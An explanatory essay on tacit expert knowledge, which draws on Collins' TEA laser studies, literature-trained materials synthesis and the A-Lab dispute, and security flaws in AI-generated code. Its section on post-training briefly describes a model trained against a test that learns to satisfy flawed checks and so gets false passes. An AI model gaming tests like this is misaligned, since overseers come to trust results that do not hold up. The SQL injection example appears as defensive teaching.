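# Tacit Expert Knowledge, Public Training Text and the Expert Testing of AI-Generated Code and Designs

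## What tacit knowledge is, and what public text leaves out

Tacit knowledge is what a skilled person knows how to do or judge but has not put into words, and perhaps cannot. The idea comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist turned philosopher, who wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell." For example, almost anyone can pick a friend's face out of a crowd without being able to explain how.

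Large language models, the programs behind systems like ChatGPT and Claude, learn first from public text such as web pages, books, papers and open code. Programmers use them to write software, and engineers have begun to ask them for circuits, machine parts and factory control programs. If much of what engineers know was never written down, a model that learned from text may lack it, and the gap may show up in the model's code or designs. How much this matters depends on what is missing and whether anything other than text can supply it.

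People often call two other kinds of knowledge tacit as well. Implicit knowledge isn't stated anywhere, but someone could work it out from other available information. Private knowledge is written down, but a company or a confidentiality agreement keeps it from outsiders.

### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

Harry Collins, a sociologist at Cardiff University who has watched scientists at work since the early 1970s, classifies tacit knowledge by what keeps people from writing it down. Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could put into words but haven't, because they guard it, assume everyone has it, or have never noticed it. One example, described in detail below, is where to mount a heavy capacitor in a new laser.

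Somatic tacit knowledge is held in the body. When Matsushita, now Panasonic, began work on a home bread machine in 1985, its engineers could not mechanise kneading, which takes a baker years to master. Ikuko Tanaka, from the software team, apprenticed herself to the head baker of an Osaka hotel and noticed that he twisted the dough as he stretched it. The team then needed a year of trials to make a prototype do the same. Research can therefore sometimes put this sort of knowledge into words, but only with considerable effort.

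Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a group, and people pick it up by living in the group. The rules of a spoken language are the standard example. In engineering, one example is knowing which published criticism of a design deserves an answer. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, revisit a small survey in which Collins sent physicists a paper by a physics professor attacking the way they built gravitational-wave detectors. One respondent praised the text, the equations and the figures, but the physicists still ignored the paper. They had never heard of the journal or the author, the citations were circular, and the style seemed wrong. One could try to turn this judgement into a rule, for example by counting self-citations, but nobody could tell where to set the limit.

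### The laser that nobody built from the papers

*The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) provides the best evidence that such knowledge matters in practice. It traces how British laboratories learned to build a new gas laser, the TEA ("transversely excited atmospheric pressure") laser, which runs on carbon dioxide at ordinary air pressure. Laboratories wanted high pressure because it promised more power, but above a tiny fraction of an atmosphere, an electrical discharge in a gas tends to collapse into an arc. The solution was to send the current across the tube instead of along it, in pulses too short for an arc to build up.

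A Canadian defence laboratory, which Collins called Origin, had a working model early in 1968, but military secrecy delayed its announcement until 1970. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had already built one of the simpler versions could build another in a few days.

In the summer of 1971 Collins found two government laboratories and five university departments in Britain that had built the laser or were trying to. He interviewed people at all seven, inspected the apparatus, and later visited the five North American laboratories where the technique originated. The laser suited his purpose because there was no disputing whether one worked. He recalled in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021) that a working laser could make the laboratory wall smoke.

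Nobody Collins spoke to had built the laser from written sources alone, including preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. Scientists left some information out deliberately. A member of Origin told him that an article proves you have done the thing but is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it." Scientists withheld information from visitors more politely, by answering their questions but volunteering nothing, so visitors learned only what they knew to ask about.

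Secrecy was only part of the problem, because the people with working lasers did not know what made them work. One builder had four theories that contradicted each other. One source laboratory passed on equations for its curved electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very exactly. A laboratory that tried to follow the equations could not overcome the difficulties. Another British group filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked perfectly well. Collins thought that if the groups had talked to each other, they could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

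The best-known detail, from his later accounts, is the length of one lead. A circuit diagram shows the capacitor joined to the top electrode by a line. The real capacitor was about the size of a car battery, so people working from the diagram naturally put it on the bench and ran a lead up to the electrode. That lead was too long. A long lead has high inductance, which means that it resists sudden changes in current, and this laser needs a very sudden pulse. The device they built looked like a laser but did not lase. People who had spent time in a working laboratory copied the metal frame they had seen there, which held the capacitor upside down just above the electrode and kept the lead short. Collins and Thorne point out that neither group had to understand inductance for this to happen. The explanation came afterwards and was written down only then.

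Contact with a laboratory that already had a laser running did work. People visited, telephoned, or went to work there for a while; four of the twelve transfers Collins mapped involved a longer stay. One visit often failed and led to more. Collins heard of two attempts to learn from a go-between who had all the particulars but had never built the laser, and both failed. A language model trained on every article on the subject seems much like that go-between.

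Collins named most of the case's limits himself. He thought the field "untypically suitable" for his thesis, since it was new and its know-how was embodied in visible hardware. Someone could in principle reinvent the laser without reading anything. Papers can also give more detail than these did. A later article included scale drawings, instructions for making the machining tool, and part numbers. An American group that set out to build from it first telephoned the authors to ask whether the tolerances were really right.

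Collins found much the same pattern a quarter of a century later. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) follows attempts to repeat a Russian measurement of sapphire's "quality factor", a measure of how long a crystal rings after a knock. A Moscow group had reported values up to 400 million for about twenty years, while nobody in the West had exceeded about 50 million. A Glasgow team spent a week in Moscow, hosted a Russian colleague for another, and still failed. After the colleague's next visit, in June 1999, they passed 100 million. A member of the Glasgow team then repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present, so the skill had moved with the person.

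The sapphire study also names a problem that matters a great deal for testing, "mismatched salience". Two parties attend to different variables in a complicated set-up, so one unintentionally leaves out what the other needs to hear, and the other does not know what to ask. Watching each other work usually resolves this.

### Learning from talk alone

Collins holds that people can judge work they have never done, although the laser story might suggest otherwise. Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, defend what they call interactional expertise, which is fluency in the language of a practice, gained through long immersion in practitioners' talk without ever practising. Conversation will not teach anyone to build an interferometer, but they argue that it can give an understanding as good as the builders' own for making technical judgments. Managers of technical projects and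 peer reviewers depend on this expertise.

Their best illustration is an argument from 2000 between Collins and Barry Barish, who directed LIGO, the American project to detect gravitational waves with instruments four kilometres long. Barish held that noise would not stop the big machines, because a 40-metre prototype had already reached the required noise level and the extra length would provide the remaining sensitivity. Collins asked whether the prototype had been running with "power recycling", a configuration that the big machines would need to get enough light. It had not. When Collins asked whether a new configuration could bring new sources of noise, Barish said "Of course", though he regarded such noise as a matter of hard work and no threat to the principle. Collins, a sociologist who had never built an interferometer, had found a condition that the earlier test left out, which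 is roughly what a good tester does.

Collins and Evans go further with their strong interactional hypothesis, which holds that someone with only interactional expertise could in principle match a full practitioner in any language-only test. They offer it as a bold conjecture and accept that it may be wrong. To test it they use the imitation game, which is related to Alan Turing's test for machines. A judge who belongs to the group questions a genuine member and a pretender, and tries to tell them apart. Collins took the pretender's part in a game about gravitational waves and was mistaken for a physicist. By then he had followed the subject closely for almost ten years, and his contact with it dated back to 1972 (Collins, 2016, *An ‘Imitation Game’ concerning gravitational wave physics*). Collins and Evans also ran games with people blind from a very early age, expecting the hypothesis to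 fail, and were surprised when it didn't. *The Psychologist* reported similar evidence from experiments in which 20 people blind from birth showed a rich understanding of colour, learned entirely from language.

The physics result is weaker than it sounds. The organisers banned mathematical questions, left out personal ones, edited the answers to hide differences of style, and told the judges to look only at substance. The reviewer in Physics World's *Spot the physicist* objected that a mathematical problem would have exposed the sociologist at once, and that an experimental physicist in the field, when asked, called mathematics central to his work. The reviewer would also trust a physicist from another specialty to referee a paper more than a fluent outsider. This objection is strong for engineering, where calculating and building are most of the job. The result still supports a narrower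 but important conclusion, that a person can learn from conversation which questions to ask.

Collins and Thorne think the same does not hold for a model, for now, because Collins learned from years of spoken conversation inside a closed group, while models get only the written record. They concede that a model that handles speech could one day listen in a laboratory, though they think it would first need something like the broad apprenticeship that physicists go through. This is a fair description of where the models' material comes from, but it does not establish how much of a field's talk has already made its way into manuals, forum threads and published code. That share is surely larger for programming than it was for lasers in 1971.

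### What a model learns from text

Pre-training is the first stage of a model's training. Software splits an enormous body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure then computes a penalty, normally −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A *p* of 0.5 gives a penalty of about 0.69, and a *p* of 0.01 gives about 4.6. The procedure adjusts the model's numerical parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty, then repeats the process.

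Each training passage slightly adjusts the model's parameters, and no step stores a fact as a separate record. A fact that appears in thousands of documents, in many different wordings, adjusts the parameters thousands of times in roughly the same direction, while a fact in three documents hardly changes them. When asked about the rare fact, the model tends to produce whatever usually follows sentences of that kind, and the answer reads as smoothly as a correct one. With three articles on short capacitor leads and far more text on ordinary circuits, the model is likely to describe the ordinary circuit.

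Breaux and Singhal (2026) cite earlier research for this pattern in *The Impact of GenAI on the Future of Requirements Engineering*, a survey of how AI is changing the work of finding out what software must do. They describe a model's accuracy in answering questions as proportional to the number of relevant documents in its pre-training data. The relationship can't be exactly proportional, since accuracy can't exceed 100 per cent, but its direction is clear enough. Tacit knowledge is then the extreme case, because almost no documents contain it. Breaux and Singhal add that people trust a text more when it takes less effort to read, whether or not it is true.

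Gaps in the training data also limit whole skills. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, was pre-trained on almost no code and could not write programs that ran, but later models trained on code could. Developers now also let models search for documents while answering, which helps a great deal with rare facts, but only if someone has recorded them.

### Four gaps

The shortfall in public text has at least four causes, and the TEA laser happens to show all of them.

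Sometimes nobody has written the knowledge down, as was true of the upside-down capacitor at first. More text of the same kind would not have helped, because someone first had to notice the difference or stand next to a person who was doing it right.

Other knowledge is written down, but outsiders do not have permission to read it. Origin's first lasers were secret for two years, and the firms that later bought the rights received engineers' drawings and continuing advice that other laboratories did not get. A company can give a model access to its files, and a model without access can sometimes infer part of what they contain.

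Public text can also be wrong. Several of Collins's respondents thought the early laser articles would have misled anyone who relied on them. Models can cope with a famous error because the refutations outnumber it. Collins and Thorne asked 18 models whether vaccines cause autism, and all of them rejected the claim, which began with a fraudulent 1998 paper. But when people discover that a published machining tolerance is exaggerated, they usually fix their own drawing and get on with the job, so models have no published correction to learn from.

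The last gap is that the literature mainly reports successes. One British group told Collins that it had made what looked like an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to work, could not say why, and gave up. Another respondent claimed that laboratories seldom demonstrated their big lasers because these ran perhaps one day in five. A reader of the journals would have learned that people had built TEA lasers, but very little about how often they failed. Such a reader may come away far too optimistic even if every published sentence is accurate.

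### What training adds after the text

All of this describes a model trained only on public text, but the leading models are now trained on more than that. Pre-training is followed by post-training, in which developers train the model further on chosen examples, people's judgments of its answers, and tasks that a machine scores. AI companies pay specialists to write some of the examples. To score code, a computer runs the model's program against a set of tests, and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to a pass. Many models also work as agents, running tools and reading the results of each step before they continue.

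Practice against a test changes the argument more than Collins and Thorne allow. They attribute sudden improvements in models to growth in the written record or to correction by humans, but a model can also find a trick that no document contains through trial and error, much as a technician does. A circuit simulator can supply the trials where no text exists. The expert examples also help, as far as the experts can put what they know into words.

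The weakness of scoring a model by execution is that it rewards only what the test measures. A simulation of the TEA laser that treated every wire as ideal would always have accepted a capacitor placed on the bench, and a model trained against it would have learned to put the capacitor there.

### Digital shadows, and a reactor that overheated

In *Correctness, confidence, and context*, a keynote to software engineers in July, Mary Shaw (2026) of Carnegie Mellon University argued that models learn from "digital shadows" of reality. She illustrated this with the old puzzle of finding an object that casts a square shadow from the front, a triangular one from the side and a round one from above. A solid block can cast all three, but so can a folding paper cup of the kind water fountains once dispensed. The shadows don't show which object cast them, or that the object has to hold water.

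Her engineering cases are more informative than the puzzle. In one, a chemical company built a central control room that displayed data from all over the plant, but it gave less control than expected. Experienced operators had anticipated trouble from a new smell, a changed sound or a whiff of oil as they walked around the plant, and they lost those cues when they moved indoors. At a 2026 conference on software architecture, several teams reported using AI to work out a system's design from its code. They recovered most of the modules and the dependencies between them, but few of the ideas behind the design.

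Shaw's keynote argues from examples and does not measure how often the missing knowledge spoils the result. She grants that AI does well at routine engineering, where the new system resembles old ones. She also objects that models rest on statistics and so cannot support firm assurances. This objection seems weaker than she intends, because a compiler or a test bench checks a program the same way whoever or whatever wrote it. She more or less concedes this when she proposes judging AI-made parts like any others and recording, for each property, a value, its source and a degree of confidence. One entry might be "8 milliseconds, high confidence, benchmark" and another "risky interactions, medium confidence, human judgment".

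Shaw borrows a distinction between the world, where people need something, and the machine that is meant to provide it. The specification, a written statement of what the program must do, sits between the two. Verification is checking that a program meets its specification, while validation is checking that it serves its real purpose, which the specification may have missed.

Shaw gives a simplified version of an accident that shows the difference. It comes from Nancy Leveson, an authority on software safety, who described it in 1986. A computer controlled a chemical reactor. Sensors reported temperature and pressure, and the program opened and closed a valve that let in a catalyst, a small amount of which set the intensity of the reaction. The requirement for emergencies read: "If a fault occurs, leave all controlled variables as they were." One day a fault occurred just after the program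 had opened the valve. The engineers who designed the process understood "controlled variables" to mean things like the temperature and pressure in the vessel, but the programmers took the phrase to mean values in the software, such as the valve setting. So the program left the valve open, and the reactor overheated.

Suppose someone had tested that program beforehand. A verification test, written from the sentence as the programmers understood it, would trigger a fault and check that every output kept its last value. The program would pass that test and thousands more like it. A validation test would run the program against the reactor, or a decent simulation of one, trigger the fault at various moments, and monitor the temperature. It would reveal the problem once someone triggered the fault right after the valve opened, but choosing that moment takes a person who knows what the catalyst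 does. Without that knowledge, the program gets a false pass, which means it is counted as correct although it fails its specification or, as here, its purpose.

Either group could have explained in a minute what it meant by "controlled variables", but neither had any reason to think the other needed the explanation. This is a clear case of mismatched salience. A language model given the same sentence also has to choose a reading. If it chooses the wrong one and writes its own tests from it, the program will pass them, but the valve will still be open.

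## Materials science: recipes learned from published papers

Chemists usually make ceramics, battery materials and superconductors by grinding powders together and baking them in a furnace, often for hours. A recipe lists the starting powders, called precursors, and the temperatures, times and furnace gas to use. Computers can now predict huge numbers of compounds that should be stable, but those calculations don't show how to make them. Journals contain tens of thousands of recipes that worked, so researchers have trained software on them. Most of the problems with this approach come from two of the gaps in public text described above, unreported failures and unwritten details.

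### Extracting the recipes

Between 2016 and 2019, Wenhao Sun helped collect such recipes in Gerbrand Ceder's group at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. Sun and David (2024) frankly describe the results in *A critical reflection on attempts to machine-learn materials synthesis insights*.

The group got permission from publishers to download 4.2 million papers. It used only papers published after 2000 because software could not easily read older scanned pages. One program picked out the paragraphs about synthesis. Another identified which chemical was the product, which was difficult because titanium dioxide, for example, can be a product in one paper and a precursor in the next. This program replaced every chemical name with the same placeholder and used the surrounding words, such as "was prepared from", to tell the product from the precursors. The team labelled 834 paragraphs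 by hand to train it. A third program grouped synonyms such as "calcined", "fired" and "baked", and a final step balanced the chemical equation.

The software found 53,538 paragraphs about solid-state synthesis, in which powders are heated in a furnace, but it extracted a balanced reaction from only 15,144 of them (28 per cent). When the team checked 100 of the paragraphs by hand, 30 did not give a complete set of starting materials and products, so neither better software nor an expert could have reconstructed the reaction from them. A larger run in 2020 brought the total to 31,782 solid-state recipes, and a parallel effort extracted 35,675 recipes for reactions in solution.

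Sun and David find the collection lacking in volume, variety, veracity (how reliable it is) and velocity (how fast one can collect more). The solid-state recipes cover only 4,855 distinct combinations of elements, because chemists keep returning to popular battery and catalyst materials. Oxides make up 91.5 per cent of them. Chemists know of 532 combinations of elements that form ternary sulfides, which contain two metals and sulfur, but the collection has recipes for 13 per cent of those.

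Recipes vary little even for a much-studied material. The collection has 237 recipes for the superconductor yttrium barium copper oxide and its close relatives. Of these, 80 per cent use barium carbonate as the barium source, and the average baking time is 54 hours. In 2001 a one-page note in a teaching journal recommended barium peroxide instead, and Sun and his collaborators later found that it produces the superconductor in 25 minutes. The extraction had missed that note. Chemists have a reason to prefer the carbonate, since the peroxide slowly reacts with air and becomes hard to weigh accurately. But a model that picks the most common ingredient will recommend the carbonate every time.

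A recipe's reliability can depend on details missing from the published version. Chemists told Sun that oxynitrides can be easier to make in winter than in summer, that calcium carbonate can take a different crystal form in a metal container than in a plastic one, and that the way someone grinds powder in a mortar can change how well a battery material performs. Most of this is what Collins calls relational tacit knowledge, which the chemists shared in conversation but had left out of their papers.

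One model trained on the recipes predicted the published furnace temperature to within 100 °C about half the time. Another, allowed five suggestions, named the published precursors for 82 per cent of its test materials. *Inorganic Materials Synthesis Planning with Literature-Trained Neural Networks* (2019), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, describes an early planner that proposed five sets of precursors for an indium tungsten oxide that was not in its training data. Sun and David find three of the five plausible, but they are concerned about where the models' accuracy comes from. Chemists pick temperatures by Tammann's rule, which says to heat the mixture to at least a third to a half of the precursors' melting point, so a model that predicts those temperatures may only have rediscovered the rule. Published heating times may also reflect working hours, because chemists leave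 furnaces running overnight when they go home.

### The failures nobody published

Experimentalists told Sun that a publishable recipe typically takes 10 to 30 attempts. Once the product is pure, they write up the last attempt and move on to measuring the product's properties, which were their original interest. The other attempts stay in the notebook. A program trained only on published recipes therefore has no failed attempts from which to learn the boundary between success and failure.

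In 2016 a team at Haverford College in Pennsylvania went back through a decade of its notebooks on one family of crystals, the templated vanadium selenites. Scientific American's *Lab Failures Turn to Gold in Search for New Materials* reported that the team entered nearly 4,000 reactions, many of which had failed. The researchers described each reaction by almost 300 properties and trained a program to separate successes from failures. When they tried new combinations of ingredients in the laboratory, the program's conditions gave crystals in 89 per cent of cases, against 78 per cent for conditions the chemists chose. The team also turned the program into a flowchart that people could read, and drew three new hypotheses from it. One concerned how easily an electric field distorts a molecule's charge, a property that the team's experience had not led them to think important.

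That study covers one laboratory and one family of compounds, and a comparison with chemists doesn't show how much of the gain came from including failed experiments. A later experiment, which Sun and David cite, gives better evidence about bias. In 2019 Jia and colleagues found that an ingredient's popularity did not correlate with whether the reaction worked, and that models trained on randomly chosen reactions beat models trained on a larger set chosen by people. The Haverford team put its database online, and Raber reported in *Haverford College Researchers Mine Failed Experiments to Predict New Synthetic Materials Reactions* that the team hoped other laboratories would add their own failures. Eight years later Sun and David were still asking chemists to mention sensible approaches that had not worked.

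Organic chemistry has much better databases, but a similar problem turned up there. In *Machine Learning May Sometimes Simply Capture Literature Popularity Trends*, Beker, Roszak and colleagues (2022) studied more than 10,000 published examples of Suzuki coupling, a reaction widely used in drug making to join two ring-shaped molecules. They trained neural networks to predict the types of base and solvent the chemists had used, and compared them with a baseline that always picked the most popular choice.

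| What the program had to name | Most popular choice | Best standard network |
|---|---|---|
| Base, one guess | 76.8% | 80.6% |
| Base, three guesses | 93.8% | 94.4% |
| Solvent type, one guess | 29.8% | 51.7% |
| Solvent type, three guesses | 75.5% | 81.2% |

More elaborate networks did no better. Beker and colleagues conclude that the models do little better than picking the most popular option, which is fair for the bases and when the model gets three guesses. For a single guess at the solvent, though, the gain of 22 points is larger than their summary suggests. The bigger problem is that the score measures agreement with what somebody published, so a program that found a better solvent would score lower.

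Private records do not automatically solve this problem. In *Prediction of the Chemical Context for Buchwald‐Hartwig Coupling Reactions*, Genheden, Mårdh and colleagues (2022) trained models for a different coupling reaction on the electronic notebooks of the drug company AstraZeneca. The right answer was among the first three guesses about 90 per cent of the time, while Beker's popularity baseline for bases scored nearly 94 per cent. Genheden and colleagues also found that the models would need periodic retraining because chemists' preferences change, which suggests that the models had learned preferences. For the same reaction, *What can reaction databases teach us about Buchwald–Hartwig cross-couplings?* finds that the yields reported in papers and patents are skewed towards the high end.

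Beker and colleagues wanted robots to run the same reactions under many conditions, good and bad, so that a model could compare them. Some of that data now exists. Franklin, Donaldson and colleagues report in *Extracting Mechanistic Information from an Open Data Set* (2026) that chemists increasingly deposit the results of large automated screens in open databases, particularly for the most popular reactions.

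### What an expert got out of the odd recipes

The Berkeley collection led to one real discovery. Sun made it himself by looking for the unusual recipes, which a statistical model would ignore. He reasoned that round numbers and common ingredients mean the material formed easily, while a recipe calling for 835 °C or a strange precursor probably took somebody weeks to work out.

One of them was for strontium iron molybdenum oxide. The obvious method is to heat all three metal sources together.

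A 2004 paper reported that this made it "impossible to obtain a pure phase". The researchers instead combined strontium and iron first, then added the molybdenum. Sun could explain why this works. Solids react in pairs, because three grains of powder hardly ever meet at one point. When strontium reacts with molybdenum, 93 per cent of the available energy is used up in forming an unwanted compound, which leaves little to drive the last step. If strontium reacts with iron first, that reaction uses only about a quarter of the energy.

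Once Sun knew the pattern, he found 20 more examples in the collection. A robotic laboratory then tested the idea on 35 known oxides, and the two-step precursors often worked better than the standard ones. The knowledge was implicit and scattered across papers whose authors had mostly not seen the general rule. Extracting it required the text, a database of reaction energies and someone who could picture grains of powder touching. In 2024, Sun and David doubted that a language model could do the same, partly because it had no access to the energies. That reason is weaker now because an agent can look them up.

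### A-Lab: 41 materials in 17 days

Ceder's group put both the common recipes and the rule about pairs into A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Berkeley. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes how it worked.

The team chose targets calculated to be stable or very nearly stable from the Materials Project, a public database of computed compounds, and cross-checked them against a similar database from Google DeepMind. For each target, a model trained on the extracted recipes looked for similar known materials and proposed up to five sets of precursors. A second literature-trained model set the temperature. Robots weighed and mixed the powders, heated them, ground up the product and put it in an X-ray machine. Software then estimated how much of the sample was the target. If it was half or less, another program,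 built on the rule about pairs, proposed new precursors and the robots tried again.

Nature published *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* in November 2023. According to Chemistry World (2024), the paper claimed that A-Lab had run 21 experiments a day for 17 days and made 41 new compounds out of 58 attempted, a success rate of 71 per cent.

The results depended on the X-ray step, which identified the powder. A crystal reflects X-rays strongly at particular angles, which depend on the spacing between its layers of atoms, so a powder gives a pattern of peaks. To identify the powder, a crystallographer proposes a structure, calculates the pattern it would give, and adjusts the details until the calculated pattern matches the measured one as closely as possible. A-Lab had automated this process, which is called Rietveld refinement.

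Robert Palgrave, a materials chemist at University College London, raised objections on social media soon after publication. He told Chemistry World that the refinements were at a "completely novice human level". In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024), he, Leslie Schoop of Princeton and others then went through all the products, including two that people had finished by hand.

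### The peak that was not there

One of the disputed products was Mg₃NiO₄, an oxide with three magnesium atoms for each nickel atom. It was one of the two finished by hand, so it was not among the 41, but it shows the problem. In the predicted crystal, each metal has its own fixed positions. Chemists also know a much more ordinary material with the same formula, which forms because magnesium oxide and nickel oxide dissolve in each other in any proportion. In that material, the two metals sit at random on the same set of positions, which crystallographers call compositional disorder.

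Leeman and colleagues looked for an extra peak near 21.1 degrees, which would distinguish the ordered crystal from the random mixture. The ordered crystal should produce this peak because layers containing different metals reflect differently. In the random mixture, those reflections cancel. The measured pattern had no such peak.

They also checked the width of the crystal's repeating unit. In magnesium oxide, this unit is a cube 4.214 ångströms wide (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), and in nickel oxide it is 4.172 ångströms wide. A mixture falls in between, roughly in proportion to its composition. The A-Lab sample measured 4.203 ångströms, which corresponds to about one part nickel to three parts magnesium, the same ratio as the starting ingredients, so the sample was the familiar mixture. Even the structure file that the A-Lab team published with the paper had the metals at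 random positions, although the text claimed the ordered compound.

The robots' products had the same problem. If a zinc nickel antimony oxide had been ordered, it should have had a strong peak at 17.9 degrees, but it did not. Five lead antimony oxides matched disordered compounds that chemists had described in the 1980s, relatives of the pigment Naples Yellow. Of the 36 products that A-Lab had rated as full successes, Leeman and colleagues found no evidence for the predicted ordering in 24 and very poor fits in 18. Some products had both problems. They accepted that A-Lab had made three compounds correctly, but other chemists had already reported all three. They concluded that A-Lab had discovered nothing new.

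None of this required secret knowledge, since textbooks cover disorder. But the Materials Project contains only ordered structures, because the usual calculations cannot handle fractional atoms, such as half a nickel atom at a site. A-Lab took both its targets and their simulated X-ray patterns from that database. As with the reactor program, the test relied on the same assumption as the design, in this case that the structures were ordered, so it repeatedly gave false passes.

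It is harder to write down which mismatches matter. A missing peak at 21 degrees barely changes the overall score of a fit, and it would not matter if it belonged to a trace impurity, but here it decided the question. Leeman and colleagues point out that an expert looks at a fit with the purpose of the experiment in mind and asks what else could have produced the pattern, starting with known compounds.

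They had to base their reanalysis on data read off the published graphs, and they do not call their own fits definitive. For several compounds, the ordered and disordered versions give almost identical X-ray patterns, so the patterns cannot be used to determine which one A-Lab made. In those cases they showed that the claim lacked evidence, which is enough to reject a discovery but does not prove that the compound was absent.

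### The reply and the correction

Ceder replied on LinkedIn in December 2023 with additional data that he said confirmed the compounds. He acknowledged that "a human can perform a higher-quality refinement on these samples", but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do.

Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues did not formally correct the paper until 2026. In their *Author Correction*, they said that readers had misinterpreted their claim of novelty, by which they meant new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". After refining the patterns again by hand, they confirmed 36 of the 40 successes and called the other four inconclusive. Reviewers checked this work. They also dropped one compound because it had been included in the training data by mistake. The corrected count is 36 successes out of 57 compounds, and the title no longer includes the word "novel".

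The corrected paper counts a synthesis as successful if it produces either the ordered target or a partly disordered version of it. Leeman and colleagues had already rejected that definition, because disorder changes a material's magnetic, electrical and catalytic properties. Whether A-Lab made its targets depends largely on the definition, and the stricter one is better for someone who wanted the predicted properties. The critics were right about novelty, and the correction effectively concedes this.

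In the corrected figures, recipes learned from published papers produced 30 of the 36 compounds. This result is less impressive if most of the targets were close relatives of known compounds, because the literature would already have contained similar recipes. Szymanski and colleagues found that recipes worked more often when the reference material was very similar to the target. Only 30 per cent of the 353 recipes they tried produced their target.

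The clearest success owed more to experiment. Early attempts to make a calcium iron phosphate stalled at two intermediate compounds that had almost no energy left to react further. A-Lab's program used that result to choose a route through a different intermediate, and the yield rose by about 70 per cent. Of the 43 compounds, this is the only one in which Leeman and colleagues found no significant problem except that it was not new.

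### Checking predictions since then

Other groups have run into the same difficulties. Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, tried to make 34 predicted compounds by melting the elements together with an electric arc, and published both the failures and the successes. Six targets formed a predicted structure, and three of those were new compounds. Ten came out as disordered versions, and eleven as mixtures of other substances. The team had used the databases to exclude known compounds, but a later literature search showed that chemists had already reported three of the targets. One of these was already in the standard reference collection of crystal structures, but the Materials Project labelled it "theoretical", the label used to pick A-Lab's targets.

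Their results also suggest that software can learn part of what the crystallographers saw. A published model uses only a compound's chemical formula to estimate how likely it is to be disordered. It gave a probability above 0.5 for nine of the ten targets that were disordered, and no more than 0.20 for any of the six that formed as predicted. It was little help with the mixtures, most of which it rated as probably ordered. *Dara* (2025) automates the comparison of several possible explanations for one X-ray pattern, which is close to what Leeman and colleagues had asked for.

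Prediction can also go well. Di Gianluca and colleagues cite a group that tried to make 16 predicted compounds and succeeded with 15, all previously unreported and all with the right ordering. The group worked within one chemical family, where chemists already have good intuitions about which compounds are stable.

### Language models, and laboratories that keep their failures

Language models have made it much easier to extract recipes. The Berkeley group once needed about 40 people to spend afternoons labelling sentences together. By 2024, Sun and David estimated that one training pass over all their solid-state paragraphs would cost about 170 dollars, though an expert would still have to check the output for invented details. In his dissertation, *Machine Learning for Inorganic Materials Synthesis from Scientific Literature*, Lee (2025) describes decades of "how-to" knowledge locked up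 in text, figures and tables, and builds software to extract it. A dataset published the same year contains unwanted by-products that a language model collected from papers, so at least the partial failures are becoming searchable. But better extraction cannot recover an attempt that nobody described, and making the compounds remains the bottleneck. *From prediction to realization*, a 2026 review of language models and agents in this field, contrasts millions of predicted stable structures with several hundred that chemists had made.

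Models trained on the literature will also learn its mistakes. Two reviews from early 2026, *Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories for Accelerating Materials Discovery* and *Artificial Intelligence Empowered New Materials*, still report 41 new compounds from 58 targets, about two years after Leeman and colleagues' reanalysis corrected that figure. If a model were trained on all three papers, the wrong number would appear in its training data more often than the right one.

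Robotic laboratories can fill the gap more directly, because they can record every attempt. During its 17 days, A-Lab listed 88 reactions between pairs of substances. When a new recipe led to intermediates already on the list, the program could skip the rest of that route, which cut the number of recipes worth trying by up to 80 per cent. In November 2026, *Predicting solid-state reaction onset temperatures from high-throughput pairwise synthesis* described a more systematic use of the same laboratory. It tested pairs of powders to learn the temperature at which they start to react, so pairs that did not react also provided useful data.

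The researchers still set the furnace temperature by Tammann's rule and rounded it to the nearest 100 °C, much as a chemist would. The robots store the leftover powder from each run in a labelled vial, so a crystallographer who doubts an X-ray reading can measure the sample again.

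## Security flaws in generated code, and whether programmers notice them

Unlike chemists, who rarely publish their failures, programmers often publish theirs without noticing. Open code includes many programs that work but have security flaws, and models learn from those along with the good ones. Most of the flaws in this section and their fixes are well documented. A model may still produce the flawed version because it is more common in public code, or because nobody asked for a safer one.

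### How a flaw gets from public code into a model's output

*Asleep at the Keyboard?* (Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021) pointed out that the most likely code is not necessarily the best. The paper appeared two months after the launch of GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant.

Suppose a web form asks for a student's name and age, and a program adds them to a database. A common way to do this is to build the database command by joining pieces of text:

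`"INSERT INTO STUDENTS (NAME, AGE) VALUES ('" + name + "', " + age + ")"`

This works for Maria, aged 20. It fails for O'Brien, because the apostrophe ends the name early and the database tries to interpret "Brien" as part of the command. O'Brien only gets an error message, but the error means that whoever fills in the form can write part of the command. An attacker can use that to read or delete other people's records, which is called SQL injection, after the language of database commands. The safe form sends the command and the values separately:

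`db.run("INSERT INTO STUDENTS (NAME, AGE) VALUES (?, ?)", [name, age])`

The database now treats the values that replace the question marks as data, never as commands. Both versions will pass a test that adds Maria and checks that she is in the table.

Old advice causes similar trouble. When the maintainers of a library (a package of ready-made code) replace a risky function with a safer one, tutorials and projects that use the old function stay online. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026) cites research in which models frequently defaulted to outdated or insecure practices.

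The libraries that generated code uses make a large difference to its security. In *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) asked models for code that reads YAML, a format for settings files. A popular Python library has a safe loader and an old one that can run code hidden in the file. The unfinished program given to the models already imported the unsafe loader, and most answers used it. Of the working Python programs, 80 per cent were insecure, compared with none in JavaScript, where the loader is safe by default. Python did better when the task was to check the signature on a login token. Models got this wrong in 73 per cent of working Go programs and 71 per cent of working C programs, but in only 4 per cent of the Python ones, because the Python library does not continue until the programmer names the signing method. Somebody who understood the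 danger had built that precaution into the library, so the models followed it without being asked.

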